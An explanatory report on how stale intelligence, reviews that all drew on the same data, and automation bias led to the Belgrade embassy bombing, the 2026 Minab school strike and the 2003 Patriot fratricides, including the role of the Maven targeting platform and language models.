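Officials discussed the nomination at three CIA meetings, but nobody explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The folder then went to the US European Command and to the Joint Staff at the Pentagon. Reviewers there considered the directorate's military value, the best way to attack it and the risk to its neighbours. Because nothing in the folder indicated doubt about the location, they assumed it was right.

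European Command staff checked the coordinates on the target sheet against those in the database. An analyst from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which made the military's maps, had entered the database figures. Tenet called the check a circular process that could not uncover the original error.

Satellite photographs might have provided an independent check, but the analysts who studied them reported no flags, seals or other markings. From the ground, a bronze plaque, a green-tiled sloping roof and a large red flag more than ten metres up were visible, according to the BBC's *The night the US bombed a Chinese embassy*. Whether the images should have raised doubts is disputed. FAIR, a media criticism group, summarised a New York Times investigation in which a senior intelligence official said that any imagery expert should have noticed that the building looked nothing like a warehouse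 or a Serbian government office. But the analysts were looking for protected sites near the target and had no reason to ask whether the target was the right building.

Hamre testified that the senior officers who approve targets normally take the location as given. He believed they would have challenged this one if the target folder had described the method used to find it, but the folder did not.

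Their trust had some basis. US and allied forces struck more than 900 targets in the campaign, and Hamre based his figure of 99.9 per cent success on knowing of no other target that analysts had placed in the wrong building. The figure was provisional, because investigators had yet to explain 14 of the campaign's 30 cases of unintended damage. It also included targets that were easy to identify. Hamre said that a refinery or a railway yard is simple to recognise from above, while an office building in a large city is much harder to locate. The overall success rate was therefore weak evidence that analysts had correctly located an office in New Belgrade.

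Several national intelligence agencies were supposed to review any target developed in Washington, but nobody outside the Defense Department examined this one further. According to the New York Times investigation, the analyst worked in a small CIA office that dealt with weapons proliferation and had no experience of targeting. He downloaded a Pentagon form and filled it in himself, which made the proposal look more advanced than it was. Other agencies would also have found the old address in their databases, so their review might not have caught the error unless they had asked someone who had been to the embassy.

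### The officer who doubted the target

One intelligence officer thought it was the wrong building. He wasn't involved in reviewing the target and heard about the nomination by chance, but he remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away.

Tenet gave this sequence of events. On 4 May the officer telephoned the task force in Naples running the US part of the campaign, told the person responsible for the target about the discrepancy, and said he was trying to resolve it. That evening he obtained information that tended to support him, but he did not manage to pass it on before leaving for a training course on 6 May. When he returned to his office on the afternoon of 7 May, he was surprised to learn that the directorate was on the list for that night. He could not reach his original contact in Naples, and by the time he got through to someone else, the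 aircraft was on its way.

The New York Times account, as FAIR reports it, begins earlier, eight days before the strike, when the officer called an official at the mapping agency. The official tried and failed to arrange a meeting between the officer and the analyst who had located the building. The agency later sent the officer six more images, which convinced him that the building was not the directorate.

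In both versions, he never reached anyone senior enough to stop the attack. The staff in Europe told investigators they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. Officers in Naples told the New York Times that he had not made his questions sound serious enough. The CIA was also partly responsible. In an October 1999 memo, *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing*, the CIA's accountability board asked why an employee who had discussed the possible error on 7 May had not told his supervisor.

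The staff in Naples were understandably not alarmed, because the caller was a stranger with a partly remembered fact, while the target folder had come through the CIA, European Command and the Pentagon. Those approvals looked like several pieces of evidence against the caller, but they all rested on the lines one officer had drawn on a map. Although the caller did not know that the building was an embassy, taking the target off the list while someone checked the address would have been enough to prevent the bombing.

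### China's rejection and the claim of a deliberate attack

China has never accepted this explanation. CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing* reported that the Chinese foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, told Pickering that China did not believe the attack was an accident and wanted a satisfactory explanation. After a second US briefing in April 2000, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) set out China's reasons. It said that the embassy had unmistakable symbols and was clearly marked on US maps, that the directorate was half a kilometre away and looked completely different, and that it was hard to believe the review had failed at every level.

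In October 1999 two European newspapers, Britain's Observer and Denmark's Politiken, alleged that the attack was deliberate. They cited unnamed NATO sources who said the embassy was relaying radio traffic for the Yugoslav army and that NATO had therefore taken it off a list of prohibited targets. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, called the story "balderdash". The British government told Parliament in December that it still regarded the bombing as a "tragic accident" (Hansard, 1999).

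Pickering had already argued in Beijing that the United States had no motive, since it needed China's support in the UN Security Council to settle the Kosovo conflict. He also argued that a conspiracy was implausible because the errors arose in separate places and some database errors dated from 1997.

Journalists who investigated independently mostly accepted the US account that the bombing was a mistake. William Arkin, a critic of the air campaign, blamed a careless CIA map-reader in Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000). Steven Lee Myers of the New York Times interviewed more than 30 officials and found no evidence of intent, but he found more missteps than the government had admitted. FAIR objected that Myers's article identified none of its unnamed officials as European, whereas the Observer and Politiken had relied mainly on Europeans. Myers said in Columbia Journalism Review's *NATO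 bombed a Chinese embassy* (2024) that no reporter had since matched the two newspapers' claims. The newspapers' reporters had told the BBC in 2019 that they stood by those claims.

The bombing is evidence about data quality only if it was an accident. An accident is the better supported explanation, because the case for intent still depends on anonymous sources. The reviewers did not work from separate information, so one wrong estimate and one stale record were enough to mislead all of them. This weakens China's strongest argument, that so many reviewers could not all have failed. The two accounts also conflict over the no-strike list. A dated copy would show whether it listed the embassy at its old address, as US officials say, or whether somebody had removed the entry for the new one.

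### Punishments and promised reforms

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee and gave six others warnings or reprimands that barred them from raises and promotions for a year, according to Swan's Voice of America report *CIA-Embassy* (2000). The six included a senior officer and four managers. The Chinese government said the Americans had told it of eight punishments. Tenet praised the officer who had raised the alarm, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage protesters had done to US diplomatic buildings.

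The promised reforms mostly concerned the databases. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the mapping agency set up rapid procedures for urgent corrections. US agencies would have to report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened, and in future conflicts the United States would ask other governments to help locate their buildings. Hamre suggested that target folders describe how analysts had found each target's location, with stricter standards for city offices than for large, distinctive sites such as refineries.

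The reporting rule suits embassies because diplomats announce a move and other diplomats notice it. Schools and clinics don't notify foreign intelligence services when they open or close, and in 2026 an out-of-date record again preceded a US strike, this time on the school in Minab. Hamre's suggestion applied more widely, because a reviewer who could see that a location was based on guessed house numbers would have had reason to doubt it for any type of building.

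A reviewer with such a doubt would still have needed someone to ask. One of the disciplined CIA officers later sued, arguing that his boss could have prevented the bombing by checking with people who knew Belgrade firsthand, according to the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*. He had an interest in blaming his boss, but the US government had conceded much the same point in 1999. Three CIA meetings and reviews by two military staffs had not improved the officer's estimate because nobody involved had obtained new information about the street. The man who came closest to stopping the strike remembered where the directorate was, but he had no authority over the strike.

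## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country, killing at least 157 people, most of them children. According to the preliminary findings of US military investigators, the missiles hit a building that was on the planners' target list, but the intelligence behind the listing described the building's use about ten years earlier. This error differed from the one before the Belgrade bombing, when a CIA officer placed the intended target organisation in the wrong building.

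The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, satellite images and people in Minab.

### A school on a former naval base

The two-storey school stood on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of that base. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed that nearby watchtowers had been removed and that the building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from as early as 2017. The school also had a website and was active on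 social media, according to a Reuters investigation that Air Force Times cites.

More than 30 Iranian schools share the Minab school's name, which means "Good Tree". A teachers' union representative said in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that these schools serve children from families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some of the Minab pupils were children of officers at the base, while others came from local families. Both girls and boys studied there, in separate rooms, although many reports call it a girls' school. The ties to the Guard did not make the building a military target, because children are civilians whatever their parents do.

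### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and staff at the school in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10:45, but a father whose two sons died in the strike told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting for them at the door when the first missile hit.

The number of missiles is also uncertain. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian harm, counts at least two that hit the school and a pharmacy beside it. The Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school but found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

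The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. A video verified by The New York Times shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. The preliminary US inquiry also concluded that the United States was responsible. President Trump first blamed Iran and still said in the summer that he did not think the United States was responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is running the war, later testified that the attack "correlated" with a US strike.

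The US military opened a formal investigation in March (NPR, carried by Michigan Public, 2026). Cooper said on 19 May that it was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). However, Cohen reported for CNN in July that the investigating officer had submitted a first version of the investigation in April and that CENTCOM had held it since (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

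Cohen's sources also said that nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts usually review all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was intended to replace that stage. CENTCOM also restricted access to the inquiry's interviews, although they could have helped commanders who were still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

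The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran expressed deep shock at the strike on 4 March (TimesLIVE, 2026) and then began investigating it, according to Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school*. By mid-September, UN-backed experts had cited possible US war crimes in strikes on Iran, according to a news report linked in Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

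### The death toll

Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, so the early figures came mainly from Iranian officials and state media.

| Origin of the figure | Reported by | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, first evening | Associated Press | at least 108 |
| Iranian state media, next day | Associated Press | about 150 |
| Iranian officials, by 11 March | The New York Times | at least 175 |
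| NPR, 12 March | Michigan Public | at least 165 |
| Bloomberg, 19 May | Bloomberg Government | about 180 |
| Iranian state media, later total | Associated Press | 168 |
| Iranian state media, in CNN's version | Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Named victims, by summer 2026 | Airwars | 157 to 168 |

Some of the confusion arises because 168 is reported both as the total number of deaths and as the number of children killed. Airwars identified 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 members of the school's staff. A toll that includes only 14 adults is inconsistent with that list. The Airwars minimum of 157 is the best-supported figure because it is based on individual names that other researchers can check.

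### The entry in the target database

A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or CENTCOM's intelligence staff was probably responsible for keeping the Minab entry up to date.

The DIA gave CENTCOM a "target coding" that labelled the school building as military, and CENTCOM officers used the outdated data to create coordinates for the strike, according to people who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times. The investigators did not yet know whether the DIA also held newer information. One of The Post's sources said that the United States had identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area but did not know whether planners had mistaken the school for it.

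The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and Iran's navy became a leading target only with this war. That may explain why the entry received little attention, but nobody has shown that it does.

The United States did have the correct information. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account. The CIA had lost track of the Chinese embassy's new address in Belgrade in a similar way.

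Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating the entry. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon kept revalidating the school as a military target after the analyst raised the concern. Kaine relied on public reporting, and the Pentagon has not explained what those reviews involved.

The imagery used for the target was seven years old, according to The Decoder. But images from about 2019 should already have shown the wall, the separate entrances and the play area. If they did, their age cannot fully explain the mistake, and either nobody examined them closely or those who did were not checking whether the building was still part of the base.

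The target database, the MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. The DIA plans to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the MIDB. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data on Syria were 10 or 20 years old. A DIA spokesperson did not directly address the flaws or the delay and referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work.

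MARS might have helped if it had been ready and engineers had connected it to the tool containing the analyst's note. But linking the two would only have put conflicting descriptions of the building side by side. Someone responsible for the entry would still have had to find out which description was true and correct the entry.

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) summarises a former DIA analyst's testimony in a Sky documentary that the backlog was a familiar problem. According to the analyst, internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but staff took far longer. They had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Analysts warned senior staff, who considered the level of maintenance acceptable.

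This is one person's account, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years, so even the five-year limit would have required two reviews in that time. Since reviews of the building took place, a stricter timetable might have achieved little unless reviewers also had to obtain a new image or check another source.

### The warnings about old intelligence

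CNN reported that senior officers bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets, and analysts could not update all the entries before the strikes began. Two of CNN's sources said the officers went ahead for "expediency", to provide targets quickly at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

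The warnings reportedly concerned the age of the intelligence, so old entries for a school and for a missile depot still in use could have carried the same alert. But the alerts did identify the entries that needed checking, and a fixed building is much easier to check than a moving lorry. Just Security notes that the change was visible in unclassified satellite imagery.

If CNN's account is right, people made the value judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve for them. The warnings gave commanders reason to think each target was less likely to still be military. By proceeding without a check, they accepted a greater risk of killing civilians in return for speed. The law of war requires all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take them.

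The claim about the warnings comes from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed or rebutted it. The inquiry's full report could show who saw the warnings, what information they contained about this building, and whether anyone asked for a delay.

### Whether anyone vetted the target

CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether the command asked for formal vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. But three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the speed and scale of the operation.

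Reviewers should have had another chance to catch the mistake shortly before the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers normally check planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison for Minab.

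Imagery checks and legal review would have helped little if the reviewers had relied on the target folder. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could have compared the entry with a recent photograph, and staff are expected to use its imagery when data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) are old. Just Security points out that a lawyer who saw only the DIA's classification of the target would have had no reason to object.

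The no-strike list could have separately identified the building as a school. But it was well known in the Pentagon that the list was out of date, according to Wes Bryant, who began working in 2024 at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office set up to reduce civilian harm. Bryant told the Associated Press that the office stopped updating the list after Hegseth cut the office's staff. Air Force Times reported that the office lost about 90 per cent of its workforce and that CENTCOM's team for assessing civilian casualties shrank from ten people to one.

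A former Pentagon official called the strike a natural result of these changes. The cuts removed people who might have recorded the school elsewhere, though it is unknown whether they would have reached this school in time. The cuts cannot explain why the target entry was wrong, because it had been wrong for years.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had become a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he had struggled to find people for targeting jobs as early as 2017.

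### What the Maven Smart System did in the war

The Maven Smart System is a planning platform made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven and combines satellite and drone imagery, radar, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), officers identify a target, and the system finds the friendly unit best placed to strike it and proposes a route and munitions. After the strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this replaced "eight or nine systems".

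The platform uses language models. One of them, Anthropic's Claude, scans and summarises documents, according to Albergotti. Air Force Times reports that Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

Accounts differ on how far the software chose the targets. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to the Post, Maven suggested targets during the planning for Iran, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by priority. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that xAI's Grok model generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets that US forces struck in 96 hours. The accounts may differ partly because "generate" can mean discovering a site, retrieving it from an old list, or moving it up a ranking.

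Maven helped US forces strike quickly. They hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Cooper said in March that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

There is much less evidence about Maven's role in targeting the school. The building was on a US target list, and a former senior defense official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not been on one before the campaign. The United States had been preparing targets for a possible war with Iran for decades. Albergotti's sources likewise said the compound would have been a deliberate target from an existing list, and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. But Klare, summarising a preliminary CENTCOM assessment, writes that the school had been added to an AI-generated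 list without adequate human supervision.

Maven probably handled this target at some stage, but this is inferred from its role in ranking targets for the campaign. No public evidence shows that software first identified the building as military, and the DIA's outdated coding is enough to explain that identification.

### Whether people or AI were to blame

In March, Albergotti reported in Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who had built the target lists. These sources said the list builders had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

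Crootof (2026) reached a similar verdict for different reasons in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, published in Lawfare in April. Crootof, a law professor, blames the Pentagon for how it makes decisions and for abandoning earlier work on civilian harm. Crootof argues that AI does add to the danger, because it spreads the effects of bad data faster and at greater scale, and that putting a person in the loop does not solve the problem, because people tend to defer to machines.

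Woodcock and Dorsey argued in Opinio Juris in July that AI turned faulty intelligence into operational decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to check it, even if AI did not necessarily create the fault. Just Security had earlier suggested that if Maven took in old DIA codes without verifying them, it may have made an old mistake look like the result of fresh analysis.

In September, Bloomberg published an account of the unreleased Pentagon inquiry. According to Chennamkulath's summary, officials familiar with the findings named outdated intelligence, an incorrect classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. In March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The September account is stronger evidence on this point because it draws on a later stage of the inquiry, but "heavy reliance"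 could mean, for example, that officers accepted Maven's list without checking it or that they used Maven to plan more strikes than they had people to review.

The accounts agree that the record was out of date, but disagree mainly about whether faster targeting removed a chance to correct it. Defense One (2026) argues that the strike shows Maven moving the process faster than people can validate it. There is some support for the opposite view, because staff had years to correct the entry without the pressure of a war and still passed the building as a military target.

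Speed can increase the harm even if it doesn't make any entry less reliable. Suppose one entry in a hundred describes a civilian building as military. A force that strikes 100 places from the list will hit one such building on average, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit ten. This would happen even if the software read every entry correctly. A larger campaign therefore needs better records or more checking to keep the number of mistakes the same.

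Slower planning would have saved the school only if somebody had used the extra time to look at the site again. CNN's report suggests that this was possible, since its sources say commanders skipped updates to supply targets quickly. On the present evidence, people left the entry uncorrected and chose to proceed despite warnings, while AI made it easier to strike many targets before anyone had checked them. How much AI's effect mattered at Minab will remain uncertain until the Pentagon releases the inquiry or enough of Maven's records to show how the school moved through the system.

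### Changes to Maven and to target review

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven system since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises further reporting by Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. CENTCOM has also added more open-source intelligence on civilian activity and tightened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

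This kind of check compares the official entry with other evidence. The entry described the Minab building as part of a naval base, but public maps and satellite images showed a play area, and the school had a website. Software that compared these sources could have flagged the conflict and sent it to an analyst. Targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times had suggested a similar comparison with services such as Google Maps.

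The main advantage is that people can concentrate on the doubtful cases. Suppose that a force plans to strike 5,000 places, 100 of which have become civilian since analysts listed them. If the software finds 90 of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it will produce 335 flags and miss 10 civilian places. At twenty minutes each, people could examine the flagged places in about 112 hours, compared with about 1,670 hours for all 5,000.

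However, Maven cannot correct the official database, because only the organisation responsible for a record may change it. This restriction is sensible because an online map may be wrong or show a neighbouring building, and software that changed records automatically could spread the mistake to every command. An enemy who learned that a school's website was enough to remove a target could also put up websites for fake schools.

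However, a flag in Maven does not change the original database entry. An officer who opens the database through another system may still see a military facility, and Maven may receive the same wrong entry again at the next update. The analyst's 2019 note had the same weakness, because it was correct but was not in the database that planners used. To prevent a repeat, each flag would need to create a correction request, assign a named person to answer it, and block the strike until they do. The published accounts of the changes do not describe such a rule. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause deadly mistakes.

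### Whether more AI would have prevented the strike

Albergotti claims that AI could have prevented the strike, and it could plausibly have detected the school. The clues were public and needed no expert interpretation. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. A program that searched the web for every address on the target list would probably have found it too, without the fatigue that human analysts would feel after a few hundred addresses. Military experts told Albergotti that the building would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

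The Pentagon already had Maven and computer-vision software, but nobody has shown that staff used either tool to check this building for civilians. Planners could also have found the information without AI. An internet search would have taken one person a few minutes, although checking thousands of targets this way would have taken a large staff. The strongest case for more AI is therefore that it makes this simple check practical for a long list of targets.

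Maven's image recognition has a mixed record, especially in bad weather, so it would be a less reliable safeguard on its own. Public information also has gaps. The Minab school had bright walls, a sports field and a website, but a clinic that moves into an old barracks may have none of these.

Even a correct flag would have had to reach someone willing to stop the strike. A message that a target appeared to be a school would have been harder to dismiss than a general warning about old data, so it might well have succeeded where the earlier alerts failed. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders had already approved targets knowing that the intelligence on them was out of date. Shanahan told the Post that anyone who expected AI to "magically solve the fog and friction of war" was lying. He had argued since Maven's early days that its biggest challenge was getting current and accurate data.

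## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot air-defence system works from radar measurements that are seconds old, whereas the records behind the Belgrade and Minab strikes were years out of date. Even so, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing all three people aboard. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, also examined a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

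Patriot's main task in that war was to stop Iraq's short-range ballistic missiles. Its crews engaged nine and almost certainly hit them all, which the board called a substantial success. The same software and training also produced the two fatal errors.

### How a battery identifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, where two soldiers sit at screens. The radar follows each object as a "track", a running record of its position and movement. It can handle between 90 and 125 tracks at once, according to UPI (2003). Software compares each track's speed, height and path with criteria for different kinds of aircraft and missile, then displays a symbol for the class that fits.

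The battery also uses identification friend or foe (IFF). It sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. In Iraq, coalition aircraft used an encrypted version, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1.

A correct transponder reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that a track is hostile, because an aircraft with a broken transponder is as silent as a missile. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles, or more than 4,500 flights for each missile. If one flight in a hundred had failed to reply, the silent tracks would have included about 45 friendly aircraft for every missile. The software would have had to distinguish the aircraft from the missiles by speed and path alone.

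Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system with a human on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where the crew can influence an engagement. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

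### The British Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator had to approve the shot.

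The Patriot battery had no IFF reply from the Tornado. Ground staff had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 IFF before the flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Tornado's crew could not follow the procedure for failed IFF because they did not know about the fault.

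The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes either, though they would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in that mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew contacted battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. They therefore had little information about other aircraft in the area.

The inquiry says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better for the whole engagement, since its members had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The shorter figure may describe only the final stage. The difference matters because the inquiry also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change.

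### The US Navy F/A-18, 2 April

In the second case, the track was false or badly wrong. Since before the invasion, Patriot screens in Kuwait had been showing missiles that did not exist. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a television journalist embedded with a Patriot battalion, describes an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, bursting into the operations centre and shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had already seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the marines in Kuwait.

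A possible cause is that Patriot radars were interfering with each other. A radar works out distance by timing an echo:

distance = (speed of light × time) / 2

If a pulse from a second Patriot radar bounces off the same aircraft and reaches the first radar 0.1 milliseconds after the first radar's own echo, the first radar would record a false object 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft, because light can travel 15 kilometres out and back in that time. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol calculates that, at certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the false object would appear to move and descend like a short-range ballistic missile. Postol calls his explanation a guess, but Hawley also reports that investigators later blamed radar interference for the false track on 2 April.

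That night Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier after a mission over central Iraq. One Patriot battery reported a missile, and the battalion's command centre accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. According to the official summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made all three groups "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

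Riggs's sources say the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the second battery's own position. The operators had only seconds left. Another display would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone checked that display.

They may not have meant to fire at that moment. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered launchers into standby so that someone could check each engagement before firing. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know about the setting or forgot it. Hawley believes that the Patriot missile's seeker then looked for a ballistic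 missile, found none and locked on to White's aircraft.

According to the Post, the official summary says instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version is more convincing because it explains how the order led to the launch, and Riggs's sources also describe an automated launch after an order to ready the launchers. The full sequence may never be known because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

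About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the second F/A-18 in White's flight as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the apparent threat and had time to examine the flight data, and they held fire. This account comes from unnamed Army sources, but if it is right, the officers prevented a third fatal error by checking information that the symbol on the screen did not show.

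### Which failure mattered most

US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,500. But these two losses made up 18 per cent of the units' eleven engagements, because friendly aircraft so outnumbered missiles that even a tiny error rate produced a large share of false positives. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could be expected to happen.

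Engineers had based the Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles on weapons from around the world, so the criteria were broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land. The RAF inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria might have saved the Tornado even with its transponder broken, but they would have been less useful against a false track that closely resembled a real Iraqi missile.

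US Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to its failed IFF, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war and in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. However, even perfect transponders cannot remove a false radar track 15 kilometres from the nearest aircraft.

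The isolation of Patriot batteries is another plausible cause. The RAF inquiry judged that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. But in the F/A-18 case, the batteries and the command centre were in contact, and sharing reports only made their operators more certain of the same mistake. If Postol is right about the interference, the radars were creating the false tracks together, so one radar's report could not independently confirm another's. A link to another kind of sensor, or to a current plan of friendly flights, would have been a better check.

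Hawley puts more weight on training and trust. Army investigators criticised Patriot units for "rote drills" and for teaching crews to trust the system without question. The RAF inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot, with little practice in spotting false alarms. Such training encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubts. Hawley does not mainly blame the operators. Tests before the war had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it.

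Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would have had so little time and information to overrule the software. Ding blames the way the US military buys software. Engineers settled the design early, and soldiers tested it only when major changes had become too expensive. This account explains well why known faults were still there in 2003, but it explains less well why one battery fired on 2 April and another, with the same equipment, did not.

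Scharre calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", a term for failures that become inevitable in complex systems whose parts interact quickly. The main weaknesses were already known, though the exact sequence of events on 2 April was hard to foresee. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned of the dangers of relying on automatic mode. He thinks specialists can predict the kinds of error that will occur but not when or how often.

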